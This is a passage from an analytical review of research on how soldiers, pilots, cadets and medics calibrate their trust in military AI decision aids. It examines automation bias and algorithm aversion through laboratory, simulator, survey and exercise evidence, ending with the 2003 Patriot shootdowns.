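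Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper that found the opposite pattern. Participants who met wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. Lee and See would call this functional specificity. It is partly good news, because participants did not reject the whole aid when one function failed. But training has to include each kind of failure. An analyst who has practised spotting farm trucks that Maven labels as missile launchers may be no better at finding a launcher that Maven has missed.

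A larger experiment shows more clearly how much less often people follow wrong advice after failure training. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), gave half of 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid was then right several times in a row before it failed again. Two of the 44 students who had already seen it fail followed the wrong advice, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. In this simulation the readings always contradicted a wrong diagnosis, so students who checked them more could also tell right diagnoses from wrong ones. But an operator who looks again at a blurred vehicle may still be unable to tell whether the AI is right.

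The early failure also lowered trust sharply. Students' ratings recovered slowly over a run of correct diagnoses and never reached those of students who had seen no failure, even though both groups used the same aid. An operator sees only a sample of a system's behaviour, and an error on the first day can affect trust more than it should. The lower trust did little harm in this case, because checking took little effort and the students who checked more caught more errors.

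### Looking without seeing

In an experiment reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 18 students accepted the aid's first wrong diagnosis. Eleven of them had opened all the readings they needed to see that it was wrong. These eleven spent no longer than usual on the readings that contradicted the aid, whereas students who caught the error spent longer on them.

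In the 88-student experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as participants had accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis and asked them what they had looked at. Of the 11 who had accepted it, six had not checked everything. Four of the other five seemed not to have fully taken in what was on the screen, and only one apparently noticed the contradiction and sided with the aid anyway. These numbers are small, but they are direct evidence that a log of checks can make an operator's judgment of outputs look better than it is. They also suggest that analysts would still miss some errors if they were required to open the sensor data before approving a target.

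The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concludes that, in both experts and novices, simple practice cannot overcome complacency and training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin experiments found that practice that includes failures, unlike simple practice, does help. But those experiments mostly tested people within hours of the training, on a system they had just learned to use.

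### Drone operators and a target identification system

In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021) tried to change soldiers' trust in a system by changing its accuracy. They recruited 22 US Army drone operators, who averaged about six years' experience. The operators spent an hour searching a crowded civilian area for an important target in a simulator the Army uses for its Shadow and Gray Eagle drones. Meanwhile, a new identification system alerted them to armoured personnel carriers, and they had to confirm or reject each alert before it disappeared. Ten per cent of the alerts were false for half the operators, and 30 per cent were false for the other half.

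The groups did not differ on two established trust questionnaires. Operators with the better system agreed more with two individual statements, that it analysed problems consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain, but they answered many questions, so these differences could be due to chance. The researchers also recorded how operators used the system, including how often they clicked on its suggested targets, but reported only what operators said. The study therefore does not show whether those with the worse system checked its alerts more carefully.

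An hour may also have been too short. If each operator had seen ten alerts, the better system would have produced at least as many false alerts as the worse one in about one comparison in five, just by chance. The study was also small. The researchers had planned for 34 participants and a large effect, but the pandemic cut recruitment and the effect was tiny.

Wilson and colleagues put more weight on a finding about tiredness. Everyone took part in the evening, after a duty day of 12 hours or more, and the gap in trust between the two systems was widest among the most tired operators. They suggest that tired people have less effort to spare for supervising an unreliable aid, which makes them more sensitive to its failures. This would be reassuring, since exhausted crews might be expected to accept whatever appears on the screen. But dividing 22 people by system and three levels of fatigue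 leaves an average of fewer than four per group. A tired operator who stops using a system that is 70 per cent accurate may also miss its correct alerts.

### Pilots choosing between a human and an AI

Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, told participants how reliable their sources were instead of letting them find out. They tested 37 French student military pilots and 37 operational fighter pilots and navigators on a simulated close air support mission, an air attack on enemies near friendly troops. In each of 64 trials, participants saw two satellite images of different places that both fitted the target's description. One image came from a human controller on the ground and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. Each source had a stated reliability of 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent, and participants had five seconds to choose.

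| More reliable source, as stated | Students choosing the human | Operational aircrew choosing the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 76% | 89% |
| Neither | 60% | 71% |
| AI | 37% | 28% |

Both groups usually chose the source with the higher reliability figure, and the operational aircrew did so more often than the students. But the aircrew still chose the human 28 per cent of the time when the human was less reliable, compared with 11 per cent for the AI when it was less reliable. When the two sources were equally reliable, the aircrew favoured the human, although the researchers had expected this older, more experienced group to favour the AI. The students also leaned towards the human, but the difference was not statistically significant.

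Marchand and colleagues conclude that automation bias was absent, which holds for this choice. Preferring the human at equal reliability was not a mistake, because neither image was more likely to be right. Participants reduced their chances of being right only when they picked the human despite a lower stated reliability. Operational aircrew might have had reasons for doing so, having worked with real controllers and never with this drone. Participants could not learn from their choices, so the experiment shows how they used a stated reliability but not how they would have revised it. In an experiment by Merritt and others, which the paper cites, people learned the reliability of a human and an automated adviser by working with both. They favoured the automated adviser at first, then moved towards the human.

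### Fighter pilots and the "pull-down" effect

An operator who supervises several systems has to learn which of them to trust. In laboratory tasks, researchers had found a "pull-down" effect, in which one unreliable system lowers trust in all the others. Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues looked for this effect among 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. Dolan (2024) describes the experiment in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Each pilot flew six scenarios with four drones, watched the drones for errors, and picked one to strike a ground target. In four of the scenarios, one drone was unreliable.

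The bad drone increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly lower their trust in the good ones. Giving the drones different names and apparent capabilities, which the researchers thought might help pilots tell them apart, made no noticeable difference. The study is better evidence of resolution than most because the pilots' trust differed between drones in the same flight. However, with only 13 pilots, it could have missed a modest effect, and Lyons told Dolan that it needs to be repeated. It also had no novice group, so it cannot show that experience kept the pilots from losing trust in the good drones.

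Whether a pull-down effect would be a mistake depends on why the drone failed. If one drone has a damaged sensor, its errors are weak evidence about the other three. If all four run the same software and the failing one has misread a new kind of camouflage, the others will probably misread it too, and a pilot should trust all of them less. To respond correctly, a pilot would have to know both which drone failed and why.

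### Medics and a decision-maker who resembles them

In October 2025, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with military medics using methods from In the Moment, a DARPA programme. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the researchers first recorded how each participant prioritised casualties, such as whether they would treat an injured attacker before a victim or favour someone from a similar military background. They used desktop scenarios, followed by virtual-reality simulations of mass-casualty scenes.

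An AI then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or did not. Participants reviewed the medic's decisions and said whether they would trust the medic enough to delegate. The scenarios had no correct answer, and participants learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Dstl hopes that greater confidence in delegating could let medics treat more people sooner, but it reported no results in its announcement.

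If participants delegate more readily to a medic who resembles them, that will not be evidence that their trust is calibrated. Trust is calibrated when it matches reliability, and there is no reliability to match when no answer is correct. Two medics with opposite priorities might each delegate only to the AI that shared their priorities, even if both AIs were equally good at recognising internal bleeding. A matching AI could even be more dangerous if it shared the medic's blind spots. Cognitive resonance, one of Pfaff's measures of fit, has a similar problem.

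Similarity is still relevant, because trust includes an expectation that a system will serve the operator's goal, and a medic has good reason not to delegate to one with different priorities. To test calibration as well, researchers could add cases with a clear medical answer, have the matching AI get some of them wrong, and see whether participants became less willing to delegate such cases to it. They would also have to tell participants that it was an AI. The French aircrew treated a human and an AI differently even when their stated reliability was the same, so medics' willingness to delegate to a supposed colleague may not carry over to software.

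### Trust based on a record and trust based on familiarity

Computational reliabilism, associated with Juan Durán, is one of two accounts philosophers have offered of how experience could justify trust in an opaque system. It bases trust on testing and past performance, not on an understanding of the system's steps. Pfaff finds it adequate for identifying vehicles but not for judging plans.

One advantage is that operators can use other people's experience with the system. A new analyst could rely on the record from the first day, provided the analyst acts on it. The French aircrew did so most but not all of the time. But an overall record justifies the same confidence in every output, even if the classifier does much better in desert than in towns. The record helps analysts tell more reliable outputs from less reliable ones only if testers break it down by conditions that analysts can recognise.

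Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares an operator's familiarity with a system to a handler's familiarity with a military dog. The handler does not know what happens in the dog's brain, but after long training together can often sense when it is about to misbehave. Wood points out that pet owners may trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing less about why animals act as they do. Similarly, tank commanders can feel that something is wrong with a vehicle before they can say what.

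The proposal covers the whole life of a system. Handlers would be present while developers train the AI, and they would learn what data went into it and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide when it was safe to use and answer for the results. Afterwards, they would help to diagnose faults and have a say in retraining. Wood argues that an armed force cannot buy a trained AI and expect to use it well, any more than it could a trained dog.

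The Berlin experiments support part of this, since seeing failures changed behaviour but warnings did not. They also suggest that a handler would learn only about the kinds of failure that came up in training. The appeal to instinct is harder to support, because a dog may give signs that it is about to misbehave, whereas a classifier may draw the same yellow box around a tank and a tractor. A handler can develop a feel for such a system only if its errors follow a recognisable pattern and someone tells the handler which outputs were wrong.

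Another difficulty is that a dog usually works with one or a few handlers, while Maven has more than 100,000 users, who cannot all help train it. It might be more practical to give each unit a few handlers who know the system well and can advise everyone else.

Wood acknowledges several limits to the analogy. A mistake in networked software can spread across many weapons at once. AI systems fail because of programming errors, bad data or electronic attack, rather than fear or frenzy as animals do, so handlers have to look for different signs. Handlers may also grow too attached. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Such attachment would not weaken when the system became less accurate.

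### When experience goes out of date

Both accounts assume that the system will keep behaving as it has, but an update can suddenly change its behavior. Suppose an analyst has learned over several months that a classifier does badly in towns, and the developer then retrains it on pictures of towns. If it now does well there but worse in snow, the analyst will focus on checking the wrong labels, and an inexperienced colleague with no expectations might do better. Wood suggests involving handlers in retraining, so they would at least know that something had changed.

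Without a warning, operators could take a long time to notice that a system has become less accurate. If accuracy drops from 95 to 90 per cent, an operator can expect ten errors in the next 100 outputs instead of five. An operator who became suspicious at ten errors would notice the drop only about 55 per cent of the time, even if they learned of every error, and operators in combat learn of few.

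An enemy can also deliberately make a good record misleading. An opponent who works out that a classifier relies on gun barrels can hide them. Someone who poisons the training data, a danger Wood lists, would want the system to work perfectly in every test and fail only when a chosen marking appears. The system's record would give operators a reason to trust it even when that marking makes it fail. Wood accepts that handlers cannot be sure how a system will behave in a new environment, and thinks familiarity with the system would teach them this. That might make them cautious in a new place, but they would have no such cue when an enemy tries a new trick in a place they know.

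### Why reliable systems breed inattention

Experience can also make operators worse at catching errors, even if the system never changes. The philosopher John Zerilli, among others, argues that highly reliable systems make people less attentive. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a scale to measure how prone people are to complacency, cites several studies in which complacency was more likely with highly reliable systems. In one, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

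A medical experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), shows how people can fail after a run of good advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. Part of each gap arose because right suggestions helped. Since everyone began with the same ten right suggestions, the experiment cannot show how much those ten contributed to the gaps.

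The Berlin experiment varied how many correct diagnoses students saw before a wrong one. Those who had seen 20 were no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis than those who had seen five. But 20 correct diagnoses in two hours is a short run compared with months of service on a system that is nearly always right.

A more reliable system can be the safer choice even if its operators are less attentive. Suppose operators catch 40 per cent of the errors of a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent of the errors of one that is right 99 per cent of the time. In 1,000 outputs, operators miss 30 errors with the first system and nine with the second. The second is safer, although its operators catch only one error. Now suppose a new enemy decoy cuts the accuracy of both systems to 80 per cent, and operators still catch the same share of errors as before. They then miss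 120 errors with the first system and 180 with the second.

Commanders could try to keep operators alert with regular simulator sessions that include failures. The sessions would have to cover both missed targets and wrong labels, and use the software version in service. In the Berlin experiment, students who had seen one early failure were still checking more thoroughly than the others two hours later. No study described here has measured how often an analyst would need such a reminder over a year with a system that is right 99 per cent of the time.

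## Survey experiments with soldiers, cadets and officers

The simulator studies of drone operators and pilots tested between 13 and 74 people each. Survey experiments can reach thousands because each participant needs only a screen and a few minutes. Researchers randomly vary part of what each person sees, such as whether advice comes from an AI or a human analyst, and compare the answers. Two survey experiments published in 2026 gave targeting tasks to military participants, and both seem to contradict the common fear that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends.

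### Israeli personnel and a replica of a targeting system

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI system used in military targeting. They tested the replica on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants decided whether to approve strikes, with intelligence about the target from either the AI system or human intelligence officers.

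Shereshevsky (2026) summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

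The finding about automation bias is narrow because the experiments compared deference to an AI with deference to people. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* outlines the project, which examines whether decision-makers will defer more to AI-generated intelligence or rely more on human assessments. Someone can defer less to a machine than to a person and still defer too much to both. Suppose only 60 of every 100 recommended strikes were justified, and participants approved 90 when human officers supplied the intelligence and 80 when the AI did. They would look averse to the algorithm, but would still have approved at least 20 unjustified strikes on its advice.

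The wider gap at high collateral damage does not require any special fear of machines either. Suppose a participant believes that human officers identify targets correctly 85 per cent of the time and the system 80 per cent. If a strike would endanger nobody else, the participant might want to be 60 per cent certain of the target, and would approve the strike whether the officers or the system had identified it. If the strike would also kill a family next door, the participant might want to be 83 per cent certain, and would approve it only if the officers had identified the target. The five-point difference in trust therefore affects only the second decision. Whether this is algorithm aversion depends on whether the system really is less accurate than the officers.

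### What the explanatory data changed

The abstract, reproduced at Schneier on Security, attributes the fall in aversion to "explainable AI" features. A commenter there, citing page numbers, wrote that both experiments compared AI with human analysts, but only the second gave participants explanatory data, which consisted of three points of source data with each strike scenario. If that is right, the researchers compared two experiments instead of randomly assigning people to see the data or not. Any other difference between the experiments, such as who took part or which strikes they considered, could then have contributed to the fall.

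The extra data may also have worked by describing the target better, without explaining the algorithm. Suppose a participant reads that drone video, an intercepted call and an informant all place an enemy commander in a building. The participant can weigh that evidence whether a person or a program assembled it, and so needs to rely less on the source's reputation. This would fit the laboratory finding that explanations help when they make advice easier to check. But three details can make a bad recommendation look well supported. If all three depended on the same mistaken informant, a participant who found them convincing would be worse off than one who had distrusted the machine.

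To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need recommendations they knew were wrong, and neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions any. Both describe how readily people approved strikes, which measures only acceptance. According to the abstract, the features also led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. That would be better calibration only if it led them to reject more of the unjustified strikes, or to approve more of the justified ones without also approving more of the unjustified ones.

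Approval also depended on factors unrelated to the quality of the intelligence. According to the same reader, men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. These differences affect how much certainty people demand before approving a strike, but not necessarily how well they can tell good recommendations from bad ones.

Researchers could use the replica for a stricter test. They could give every participant some recommendations with a planted error that the source data would reveal, such as a phone that had changed hands since it was linked to a militant. They could then show the source data to a randomly chosen half of the participants and count the justified and unjustified strikes that each group approved.

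### West Point cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues used advice that was deliberately wrong. In May 2025, they surveyed cadets taking a compulsory international relations course at the US Military Academy at West Point. Of the 529 invited, 236 completed the survey, earning a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the course marks.

The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. A guide showed them three features to look for: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each whether they had been right. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds per aircraft, and part of each picture was hidden. The last five rounds were harder, with one of the three features completely hidden in some pictures.

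After most first answers, a supposed team member recommended an identification. The survey described this adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or still being tested and trained. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. Cadets could keep their answer or change it. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and their first answer was final.

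For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used the 702 people from an earlier survey of the public in nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table shows how both groups responded to the AI in the easier rounds, where they could check its advice by looking carefully at the picture.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all AI trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
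| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to right advice, as a share of all AI trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an error by following the AI's advice. The estimates in the second row come from a regression model that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. They are more useful than those in the first row because they exclude trials in which the advice was right, where this error was impossible. The cadets' estimate rests on only 20 such errors, but its plausible range of 4.4 to 12.1 per cent is still below the public's range of 15.0 to 21.3 per cent.

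The figure in the third row probably includes many people who agreed with the AI's advice, which would make it weaker evidence of algorithm aversion than it appears. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. They describe looking for cases in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but they counted 516 trials for the cadets, which is about the number of easy rounds in which 236 cadets would have received AI advice of any kind (236 × 5 × 4/9, or 524).

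If the advice was right in half of the 516 trials, cadets failed to switch to it in 229 out of about 258, or 89 per cent. But a cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly had nothing to switch to. Cadets answered 77 per cent of the practice rounds correctly. If their first answers in these trials were as accurate, about 199 of the 229 apparent rejections were cadets keeping an answer that the AI supported. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. The ratios that Schemmer and colleagues use would not count agreement as rejection, because they include only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first.

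### Whether the cadets' trust was better calibrated

Kahn and colleagues describe the cadets as better calibrated than the public, but the cadets were better at the task. Members of the public answered only 52 per cent of the practice rounds correctly, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to keep their first answer, because switching to advice that is right half the time loses them nothing on average. A cadet who recognised the tail had good reason to ignore an adviser who contradicted it, regardless of the cadet's view of AI.

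The gap between the groups remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores. But five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment may have accounted for only part of the difference in skill. Even so, teaching analysts to recognise vehicles may protect them from a classifier's mistakes as much as teaching them about classifiers would, and it would also help them when the software is down.

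Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when it described the adviser as still being tested. The description made little difference to the public sample, whose figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. The paper's summary statistics give overall switching rates about twice as high as these for both groups. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group.

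Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of the "justified confidence" that West Point tries to teach. Giving more weight to a well-tested system is reasonable if one knows nothing else about it. The French aircrew in the simulator study did something similar when they mostly chose the source with the higher stated reliability. In the West Point experiment, however, the researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right than the other. The cadets nearly doubled their rate of switching because of the description alone. In Jacovi and Miller's terms, that trust was unwarranted, because the system's actual performance did not cause it. A vendor could produce the same effect by describing its system as well tested. Cadets had only ten rounds and no feedback during them, so they had little chance of discovering that the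 description was uninformative.

The experiment also did not test training, so the headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the evidence. All the cadets had attended West Point and none of the public sample had, so any difference between the two groups could explain their different results. The cadets attended an American academy, whereas the public sample came from nine countries, and the regression did not adjust for country. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots were common. Kahn and colleagues argue that the time gap matters little because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, but they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI reflects the later date.

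The study's regression gives little support to the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. Cadets averaged 0.41 out of 1 on an index of AI background, compared with 0.25 for the public. But after adjusting for other factors, people in the regression with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. Something else about the cadets may have mattered more, such as their skill, motivation or habit of making decisions under instruction. To find out whether AI training helps, West Point could train a random half of a class before the experiment and the rest afterwards.

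Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiment could detect only errors of commission, because participants never had to notice something the system had missed. They say sergeants, officers from other services and mid-career officers might respond differently. They also note that standing orders could require operators to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, in which case the fault would lie with the organisation and not with any individual's judgement. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the military.

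### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which ran the same aircraft task with about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall between the two. This is a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how much they understand.

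Horowitz and Kahn built an index of AI background from knowledge, tested with two quiz questions; familiarity, meaning how much people had heard or read about AI; and experience of programming or using AI applications. They estimated how likely people were to change their answer after advice from an AI. The probability was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, rose to a peak of 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent at the top. The rise was largest for familiarity alone, from 19 to 29 per cent, before the probability fell to 22 per cent.

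The rise is better established than the fall. The model's published coefficients give 16 per cent only for a perfect background score of 1, but the highest score in the sample's summary statistics was 0.86. At that score, the curve gives about 19 per cent, almost the same as for someone with no background. The curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, and three-quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31, so a minority of well-informed people determine its downward side. The simple averages peak earlier, near the mean score of 0.22. Only 25 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly.

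The curve shows how often people changed their answers, regardless of whether the advice was right. A rise from 20 to 25 per cent means that people with some background accepted more advice. It would show overreliance only if the extra switches were to wrong advice, or if the advice deserved less weight than they gave it. Across the study, people got 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, so most of them had little basis for accepting or rejecting the AI's recommendations.

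Other results also suggest that people switched when they were unsure. They changed their answers three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and slightly less often if they had done well in practice. When one of the three features was completely hidden, nobody could fully check the advice, so deferring to a supposedly well-tested adviser was sensible.

The study still gives commanders a reason to be careful with short introductions to AI. A demonstration or an afternoon's briefing is likely to give a soldier familiarity, which was associated with the sharpest rise in acceptance. But Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background rather than assigning it. People who had heard a lot about AI may have differed in other ways from those who had heard nothing, so the results do not show that a briefing would change anyone's behaviour. The Berlin experiments suggest that letting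 people see the system fail during the introduction could reduce the risk.

### What officers and cadets say about AI

Other researchers have asked military personnel about AI without giving them any outputs to judge. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about their trust in AI for strategic decisions. The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents read descriptions of hypothetical systems and say how much they would trust each one. The systems' features, such as the amount of human supervision, vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers trust.

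A conjoint experiment can separate influences on trust that officers might not be able to separate themselves. It is a good way for a developer to find out whether officers would trust a system more if it left the final decision to a human. It cannot show whether they would recognise a bad recommendation from such a system, because they read descriptions of systems that include no recommendations. The experiment could also reveal features that raise trust without making a system more accurate, which a tester might then watch for in a vendor's presentation.

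Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow earlier studied American cadets' attitudes to AI in future wars. Kahn and colleagues summarise this work as finding that military respondents trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about how armed forces should use and oversee it. The West Point cadets gave similar answers. Kahn and colleagues calculated net agreement with each statement by subtracting the percentage who disagreed from the percentage who agreed. Net agreement that AI has many beneficial applications was 87.7 among the cadets and 72.5 among the public. Net agreement with being worried about AI's dangers was 36.2 among the cadets and 16.2 among the public. The cadets and the public differed more on whether AI is "sinister" (−32.8 and 6.9) and whether it is more accurate than people (−6.9 and 26.6).

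These differences largely cancel out in an overall trust score. Cadets averaged 0.61 out of 1 and the public 0.59, although the public was more than twice as likely to make an error by following the AI. In the regression, attitudes to AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. Responses to the single statement about accuracy matched the difference in behaviour more closely, perhaps because that statement is about performance and not about whether AI is exciting or sinister.

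Surveys of attitudes are still useful for predicting whether armed forces will adopt a system. Officers at the war colleges are likely to influence which tools their units use and the rules for using them. If these officers insist on human oversight, junior operators may get more time and authority to question an output, but each operator would still have to judge it.

### AI support and ethical choices

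An Australian study tested whether AI support improves ethical choices on the battlefield. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that AI-generated inputs made no detectable difference to people's decisions. The researchers suggest this was because participants were confident in what they could perceive directly. The article discusses "vision AI", software that detects, tracks and labels objects on a screen, such as buildings, vehicles or people.

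A "person" label adds little to an image in which anybody can see a person. The ethical question is usually whether the person is a fighter, has surrendered, or is a child carrying something that resembles a rifle. A label could matter more when the operator has a poor view, but the operator would then also be less able to check it. The Australian result may therefore reflect what the software offered more than whether people trust it.

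It also shows why acceptance and aversion do not cover every possibility. People who ignore an AI altogether do not follow its mistakes, but they also do not benefit when it is right. Ignoring the labels was reasonable if they were no better than the participants' own eyesight. Otherwise, it was a form of algorithm aversion, even if nobody felt any distrust.

The researchers warn against concluding that such tools would have no effect in real operations. They call for research into when people who work closely with an AI believe its data. An experiment can also miss a small effect that could still matter over thousands of decisions.

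### From a questionnaire to combat

Surveys could make aversion to AI recommendations look stronger than it would be in war, because participants have little to lose by rejecting one. In combat, an officer who rejects a valid target may leave an enemy gun firing at friendly troops, and may have to explain the decision to a commander who wanted the strike. Participants may also answer as they think a responsible officer should, particularly if they know that researchers are studying whether soldiers defer to machines.

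The number of decisions differs even more. To illustrate AI's effect, Shereshevsky compares a human process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year with a system that produces 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. A survey participant can think about each of a handful of strikes, but an officer on the fortieth recommendation of the day, after weeks in which nearly all of them seemed sound, may give it much less attention. Reports from the war in Gaza describe officers approving targets within seconds, though others dispute how typical this was. Even if those reports are accurate, they do not contradict the Israeli experiments, because the same officers could be sceptical in a survey and hurried at work.

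The aircraft task put participants under only mild time pressure. They had 7 or 10 seconds to identify the aircraft, but this was their only job, and they faced no fatigue, danger or competing messages. Even in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, a time limit made people less able to correct a chatbot's errors.

High stakes could also improve an operator's judgement, as reward and feedback together did for Shaw and Nave's participants. Cadets earned their bonus for finishing the survey, whether or not they identified the aircraft correctly. An operator who knows that a mistake could kill civilians has a much stronger reason to check than a cadet answering questions for a fraction of a course mark. Without evidence from both settings, nobody can say whether the extra care would outweigh the extra workload, and the balance may change over a long shift.

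As in many laboratory tests, errors were also unusually common in the aircraft task, where the AI was wrong half the time. The cadets' 8.3 per cent rate of following wrong advice is therefore probably lower than the rate among equally skilled operators with a more reliable system.

### Why the samples could disagree

The Israeli personnel preferred intelligence from humans to intelligence from the AI. The cadets treated an algorithm and a human analyst almost alike. The Australian participants seemed not to use the AI's input at all. National or military culture could explain some of this variation, but the tasks differed so much that conclusions about culture would be risky.

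One difference is how much the participants could see for themselves. A cadet who has compared an aircraft's wings and tail with the guide has an independent opinion and can ignore advice that contradicts it. The Australian participants apparently trusted their own perception in the same way. A person deciding whether to approve a strike based on someone else's intelligence may have no independent view of the target, so the source's reputation matters more. That would also explain why the gap between human and AI sources closed once the Israeli participants had more detail to judge.

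The stakes also differed, because misidentifying an aircraft in the survey had no consequences, whereas the Israeli scenarios specified how much collateral damage a strike would cause. Both groups might slightly prefer human sources, with that preference affecting decisions only when people demand high certainty.

The studies also used "algorithm aversion" to mean different things. In the Israeli experiments, it meant approving fewer strikes when the intelligence came from an AI than when it came from people. At West Point, it meant not switching to the AI's correct answer, with no comparison to a human adviser. A cadet who ignored humans and machines equally would count as averse by the West Point measure but not by the Israeli one. An officer who approved slightly too many AI-recommended strikes, and far too many human-recommended ones, would count as averse by the Israeli measure despite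 showing automation bias.

All these results could come from one officer who follows whichever source seems most likely to be right, and who trusts personal observation more than a colleague's report and a colleague's report slightly more than a machine's. This officer would keep most first answers in the aircraft task, disregard labels on a clear image, and prefer human intelligence when judging a target that only others have seen. Researchers could test this by giving one group of soldiers all three tasks, with the same share of wrong outputs in each, and varying how much of the evidence the soldiers could see for themselves.

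## What exercises, combat use and accidents show

Military exercises resemble war more closely than surveys do, and their organisers can tell which of a system's outputs are correct because they decide where to put the targets. Combat and accidents show what operators do when lives are at stake, but outsiders usually learn the details only after something has gone wrong.

### Scarlet Dragon and control that varies with risk

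In 2020, during one of the 18th Airborne Corps's early Scarlet Dragon exercises, the corps's commander, Lieutenant General Michael Kurilla, asked, "How do I trust this system?" Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues (2023) observed the exercises for two years, then tried to answer his question in *Trusting AI*. The AI's main job was to predict whether certain objects were in an image and where.

They concluded that soldiers who trust such a system need to understand the context in which they are using it, what they are trusting it to do, and how it takes in data and presents results. Commanders and operators should also watch it work in conditions like those they will face. The Berlin simulator experiments are consistent with this advice, since students learned more from seeing an aid fail than from a warning.

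Pfaff and colleagues also write that when two similarly equipped armies are hunting each other's weapons, the one that completes its targeting cycle faster wins, so soldiers tend to rely on the machine even if that means taking extra risks. High reliance in an exercise may therefore reflect time pressure more than trust. Vendors also play a larger part in running these systems than they did with older equipment, so some of the soldiers' trust may be in the vendors' engineers rather than in the system.

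The study proposes adjusting how much control the machine has according to the assessed risk. A controller based on fuzzy logic, which treats a condition such as "near civilians" as true to some degree, would recommend how to divide the work between people and software. For example, it might rate a vehicle in open desert 0.1 for nearness to civilians and one beside a market 0.9. Software could then report the desert vehicle directly to the officer who assigns weapons, while an analyst examined the one beside the market.

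This would let analysts spend their time where mistakes are most likely or most harmful. It would also force commanders to make a trade-off explicit, because extra checks that protect civilians can leave an enemy gun firing at friendly troops for longer. But the controller needs accurate information. If a database lists a school as a barracks, the controller will underestimate the risk to civilians and relax the checks where they are needed.

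It also needs data on how well the classifier works in each set of conditions. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), by Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder Maven. Its accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in deserts where the weather can change the landscape abruptly.

In the best-known result from the corps's exercises, about 20 people matched the output of a cell of more than 2,000. This measures output per person, not how well those people told true detections from false ones.

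### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system classifies the objects its radar tracks and can fire automatically or when an operator approves. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

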